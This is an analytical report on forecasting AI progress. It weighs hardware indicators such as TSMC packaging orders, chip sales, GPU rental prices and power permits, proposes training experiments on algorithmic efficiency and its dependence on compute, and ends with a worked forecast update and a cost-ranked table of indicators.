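TSMC's orders for packaging equipment are one of the earliest signs of a coming change in chip production. Chen puts delivery at seven to nine months or more. TSMC then needs three months (a rough assumption) to set up the equipment and package the first chips, and buyers need another three to six months to install them. If TSMC orders equipment in January 2027, the chips would start running between about February and July 2028.

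Turning empty land into a working data centre takes up to two years, so permits and satellite images in 2026 could already show buildings for chips that will run in 2028. Most spending guidance for 2028 will come later, and chip sales will follow one or two quarters before the chips run.

| Indicator | What it measures | New figures | Lead before chips run | Reading that would change a forecast |
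|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging-equipment orders and planned capacity | How many chips TSMC can package | Irregular, often rumours | 13–18 months | Plans for the end of 2028 far from 260,000 wafers a month |
| Memory supply contracts | How many chips can have HBM | Rarely public | Probably about a year | Memory output growing more slowly than packaging |
| Power connections and permits | How many chips data centres can run | Continuous | Up to two years | Planned power growing less than 1.3× or more than 1.8× a year |
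| Capital-spending guidance | Money for chips and buildings | Quarterly | Up to a year | Several hyperscalers planning cuts |
| Quarterly chip sales | Chips that suppliers have sold | Quarterly | 3–6 months | A full year below 1.8× or above 2.5× growth |
| Chip rental prices | Demand relative to supply | Daily | None | Rents and chip sales weakening together |
| Developers' share of compute | Compute available to frontier developers | Roughly yearly | None | OpenAI and Anthropic's joint share staying near 20%, or doubling |

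The early indicators are mostly less reliable than the late ones. In July 2026 even equipment makers didn't know how much they would sell, because they were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them. Forecasters can check the rumours against the revenue that Taiwanese listed companies publish every month, but only once deliveries begin.

Memory contracts are mostly private, so forecasters generally don't know how much memory Nvidia has reserved for 2028. They can combine Epoch AI's figures for past memory use with memory makers' expansion plans, but these are a poor substitute for the contract figures.

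Permits and satellite images are public and hard to fake. By September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest could be growing at a different rate, and a permit doesn't guarantee that the owner will fill the building with chips.

Spending guidance is also public, but analysts' forecasts for 2026 rose by half in about six months. Because recent revisions have been upward, simultaneous cuts by several hyperscalers would be more informative than another increase.

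Chip sales are the most solid of the seven indicators, but a slowdown shows up in them only gradually. If growth in new sales fell from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, sales would be only 8% lower than otherwise after one quarter and 28% lower after a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 runs from 15% below its estimate to 18% above. Some of that error is the same every quarter and doesn't affect growth estimates, but changes of chip generation also make sales swing. A forecaster therefore needs about a year of sales data to be confident that growth has slowed.

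The figures for Huawei are much less reliable. Epoch AI has no revenue model for the company and warns readers not to take its ranges too literally.

Estimates of developers' share of compute should improve now that Anthropic is publicly listed, because it will have to publish quarterly accounts. If it keeps reporting how much of its compute spending goes to serving customers, outsiders will see within months whether research's share is growing or shrinking.

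### How to read rental prices

Chip rental prices rose sharply in 2026. Since January, they have risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Every chip the firm tracked rented for 9 to 143% more than it would have if its price had declined steadily over a six-year life. The firm invests in technology companies, but its figures come from a separate data provider, and other sources also show rising prices.

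Measures of H100 rental prices differ in level. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in a sample of 36 advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius had just raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports. The highest of these prices is 64% above the lowest, so a forecaster who switched from one series to another could mistake the difference for a sharp rise or fall in the market.

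Prices offer only weak evidence that customers are short of memory, the H200's main advantage. The H200's price rose much more than the H100's, but Nebius raised its prices for the two by similar percentages, 20% and 17%.

A change in chip rents alone doesn't show whether supply or demand caused it. If chip sales slow while rents rise, production is probably the constraint, and growth should recover when capacity catches up. If sales slow while rents fall, demand is weakening, and companies will probably also order less for later years. Rents are therefore most useful for explaining a slowdown already visible in sales data.

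Comparing countries is harder still. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* reports a top rate of 14.76 yuan an hour, a little over $2, and attributes the rise to demand for running finished models. One leading application had begun making free users wait a week after they reached their limit. The Chinese rent is below the American transaction price even though export controls restrict China's access to these chips, so a low rent doesn't prove that chips are plentiful.

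Futures could make GPU rents a leading indicator. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October. The contracts would extend up to three years ahead and settle in cash, according to XTB's *Secteur de l'intelligence artificielle*. *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have regulatory approval in time. In late October the regulator, the CFTC, was still deciding on its approach after receiving more than 100 responses to a request for comments (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

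If performance per dollar keeps improving 30% a year, an H100 that rents for $2.74 today should rent for about $1.62 in two years. A two-year contract trading near $2.74 would mean traders expected chips to stay scarce. The price would also include whatever buyers pay to avoid risk, and wouldn't show how many chips anyone expects TSMC to make.

### Larger training experiments

The efficiency indicators mostly measure past progress, and most have no regular publication schedule. They help with forecasts because they show how fast that progress was and whether the rate is likely to continue if hardware growth changes.

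Some of the missing experiments would be cheap. An H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed does about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $150, one of 10²² costs about $15,000, and one of 10²⁶ costs about $150 million.

The September 2026 experiment tested every combination of old and new recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Repeating it at 10²² FLOP with two recipes, two datasets, five model sizes and three runs per combination would take 60 runs and cost about $900,000. If the gain from newer data shrank at this scale while the gain from newer recipes grew, future efficiency would depend more on larger training runs. If both gains held up, efficiency progress that doesn't depend on larger runs would look more plausible.

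If the experiment used OpenWebText as its 2019 dataset, it would partly measure the benefit of having more text. A run at 10²² FLOP that balances model size and data needs roughly 200 to 300 billion tokens, which would take more than 20 passes through OpenWebText. A larger old dataset would reduce this problem. Researchers could also give every model the same post-training and test whether rewriting a small, high-quality dataset with a language model works better than repeating it.

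Larger ablations would test the claim that the Transformer's advantage keeps growing with compute. The curves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply that a Transformer needs 1/16 of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP, and about 1/110 to match one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP.

Someone could test the claim by training the larger LSTM. A result near 110 would support it, and a result near 16 would contradict it. LSTMs use modern chips inefficiently, but even at a tenth of normal speed, each run would cost about $1,500, and 100 runs to find good settings would cost $150,000. The original project was short of compute, according to Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI. Finding people who want to spend months tuning an obsolete design is now a harder problem than paying for the runs.

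To narrow the uncertainty about algorithmic progress, a result has to measure the same thing as the rate in the forecast. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress of about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. That is much slower than Ho's best guess of 10-fold, but the two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Ho's includes better data and post-training.

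### What developers could disclose

Developers could narrow the efficiency range without running new experiments. Outsiders need to know how many FLOP each model's pre-training and post-training used, and ideally the total for experiments. Ho notes in his essay that some AI researchers may already have good answers to the open questions.

Accurate compute figures matter most for measuring recent progress. If the figure for one of two models released 18 months apart is wrong by a factor of 3, the estimated annual efficiency gain is wrong by a factor of 2.1. If the models were released five years apart, the same error changes the estimate by a factor of only about 1.25. Disclosure of compute figures would therefore be especially useful for finding out whether efficiency gains have sped up since reasoning models arrived.

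A few figures for older closed models such as o1 could also settle a disagreement about catch-up rates, probably at little commercial cost. The MIRI researcher usually expects leaving out closed models to make the estimated rate too low, but o1's probable lead over Grok 3 suggests that it could make the estimate too high. The figures would show which effect is larger.

For newer models, a developer could let an outside evaluator publish only the growth in training compute since the previous model. This wouldn't reveal the size of either run, but outsiders could still separate growth in compute from growth in efficiency.

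### Testing dependence on compute

Even a precise estimate of past efficiency growth wouldn't show how a chip shortage would affect progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make.

With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for compute and a λ of 1, a team with ten times as many chips should make about 4.7 times (10^0.67) as much progress in such a trial, measured as the logarithm of the efficiency gain. If the teams with more chips made only 1.5 times as much progress, compute would matter far less than the weights imply. The trial's main weakness is that every team could still use ideas that other people had tested on huge clusters. Ho and Whitfill also point out that testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized run,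 which only a few companies can afford.

A commenter on their proposal doubted that new experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research and suggested studying what prevents AI from automating real research tasks. Such studies would help predict when AI can do the work of researchers, but not how much those researchers could achieve without more chips.

Analysing company records is a cheaper approach. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to fit two versions of a formula for how well research labour can replace compute. Four companies are a small sample, and their choices about staff and chips weren't random. A well-funded company hires more people and buys more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the results.

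Developers with few chips can help show how heavily algorithmic efficiency depends on compute. As an example of the hardware gap, Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. If the dependence is strong, these developers should fall further behind unless they copy others; otherwise, they should regularly find important methods first. But capability scores alone can't show whether a developer invented a method or copied it. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether progress comes mostly from compute-rich companies or repeatedly from the same researchers. Researchers who kept making discoveries after moving to a company with far fewer chips would be good evidence against a strong dependence on compute.

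The delay before open models match closed ones is easy to observe with each major release. Suppose open developers use 1/k as much compute as the leader at any given time, their compute grows by a factor g a year, and catch-up efficiency grows by a factor a. The delay in years is:

d = log k / (log a + log g)

If k is 10 and g is 2.5, the delay is about 7 months when a is 16 and 14 months when a is 3. A short delay therefore suggests fast catch-up progress, but only if k is known. Distillation also shortens the delay, as would a closed developer's decision to hold back a finished model for safety reasons. The delay is one of the weakest indicators for forecasting new capabilities.

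Measured speed-ups in AI research would show whether AI labour can make up for missing chips. Current figures mostly come from counts of code or from surveys. The increase in very-high-effort code that Epoch AI found at OpenAI's Codex project, for example, doesn't show whether OpenAI needed less compute to train a good model. A better test would give teams the same compute budget, let only some of them use the latest AI tools, and compare how much each team improved training efficiency. If researchers repeated this every six months and the difference kept growing, AI labour would increasingly be replacing compute.

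### Why a hardware slowdown would be the best test

A hardware slowdown would separate growth in compute from growth in efficiency, and it would do so at the scale where frontier developers work, which no affordable experiment can match.

It would still take a few years to tell whether efficiency depends on compute. Suppose compute growth drops from 4-fold to 2-fold a year. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, the time horizon grows 6.2-fold over the next two years if efficiency doesn't depend on compute, and about 4.2-fold if it depends on it fully. The gap is small because efficiency slows only gradually, and measurement error could easily hide it. After three years the figures are 15-fold and 8-fold, which would be much easier to tell apart.

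If a financial bust caused the slowdown, companies would also lose researchers, so slower efficiency growth wouldn't prove that having fewer chips was the reason. A shortage of packaging or memory would better isolate the effect of chips, and rising chip rental prices would help identify such a shortage. Developers might also protect research by serving fewer customers, so the test requires figures for experimental compute as well as chip sales.

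A slowdown in hardware growth could improve forecasts, and researchers can prepare for one. Equipment orders may give more than a year's notice, which is enough time to measure algorithmic efficiency with a fixed set of training experiments. Researchers can then repeat the experiments once hardware growth has fallen.

### A worked update

How much could one good study help? Take Ho's best guess of 10-fold efficiency growth a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and suppose a new study finds 3-fold with a standard error of 0.3 in log₁₀ units. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the updated estimate is an average weighted by precision:

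m = (m₀/s₀² + x/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

Here m₀ is the prior estimate, log₁₀ 10 = 1.00, and x is the study's result, log₁₀ 3 = 0.48. The prior standard deviation s₀ is 0.55, because an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and s is 0.3. The study gets about 77% of the weight, so m is 0.60, or efficiency growth of about 4-fold a year. The new standard deviation is 1/√(1/s₀² + 1/s²) = 0.26, which gives an 80% range of 1.8-fold to 8.6-fold a year.

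For a threshold that requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute, with training compute growing 2- to 5-fold a year, the arrival times in years are:

| What the forecaster knows | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Exact hardware growth, no study | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| After the study | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| After the study, with exact hardware growth | 4.2 | 5.5 | 7.9 |

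The study moves the median from the end of 2030 to mid-2032. The range shrinks only from 5.1 to 4.5 years, because slower growth also spreads the dates out. But the ratio of the late date to the early one, both measured in years from the end of 2026, falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Perfect knowledge of hardware growth alone would lower that ratio only to 2.7.

Hardware indicators become more valuable after the study, because knowing hardware growth exactly would then bring the 90th percentile forward by about seven months, compared with three before it.

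The calculation keeps the requirement gap at six. A forecaster who derived the gap from a capability trend would have to reduce it to about 4.4 after the study, which would leave the median at 4.0 years. The study would still change the forecast for a hardware slowdown. If hardware growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold and efficiency didn't depend on it, the forecast would be for capability to grow at 75% of its previous pace, instead of the 81% forecast before the study.

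A standard error of 0.3 is also harder to achieve than it looks. The interval of 2 to 37 that Whitfill and colleagues published corresponds to a standard error of about 0.3, but Ho's range is still wide because the existing studies could share large biases. If the new study could be off by another 0.4 because of, say, training aimed at benchmarks, its total error would be 0.5, and the updated estimate would be 5.2-fold, with a range of 1.8 to 15. The study must also provide new evidence, since Ho's guess already accounts for the published estimates.

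### Which indicators are worth the cost?

This ranking starts with the indicators expected to narrow a forecast for the early 2030s the most. The order is a judgment, with extra weight on evidence about dependence because hardware growth will probably slow before then.

| Indicator | What it mainly narrows | Expected narrowing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware slowdown | Dependence on compute | Very large, after about three years | Low to observe, but nobody can schedule it |
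| Disclosure of training and post-training compute | Efficiency rate | Large | Little money, some loss of secrecy |
| Old and new recipes and data at 10²² FLOP | Efficiency rate and its sources | Large | About $1 million, more with post-training |
| Random compute budgets | Dependence on compute | Large | Probably millions of dollars, mostly pay |
| Ablations at larger scales | Dependence on larger training runs | Moderate | About $150,000 for the LSTM test |
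| Measured speed-ups in AI research | Whether AI labour can replace compute | Moderate | High if repeated with matched teams |
| Packaging equipment and capacity | Chip growth to 2028 | Moderate | Low |
| Capital-spending guidance | Chip growth after 2027 | Moderate | Free |
| Quarterly chip sales | Current chip growth | Small to moderate | Free |
| Developers' share of compute | Growth in training compute | Small to moderate | Low |
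| Gains by developers short of chips | Dependence on compute | Small, because of copying | Low |
| Power connections and permits | Chip growth late in the decade | Small now, larger later | Low |
| Memory supply contracts | Chip growth to 2028 | Small, because few are public | High |
| Delay before open models catch up | Catch-up rate | Small for new capabilities | Low |
| Chip rental prices | Cause of a slowdown | Small on their own | Free or low |

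The best use of $1 million is probably the recipe and data experiment, preceded by the LSTM test if the budget covers both. A forecaster with no research budget can follow packaging plans, spending guidance and chip sales, and should change the hardware forecast when at least two of these indicators support the same change.
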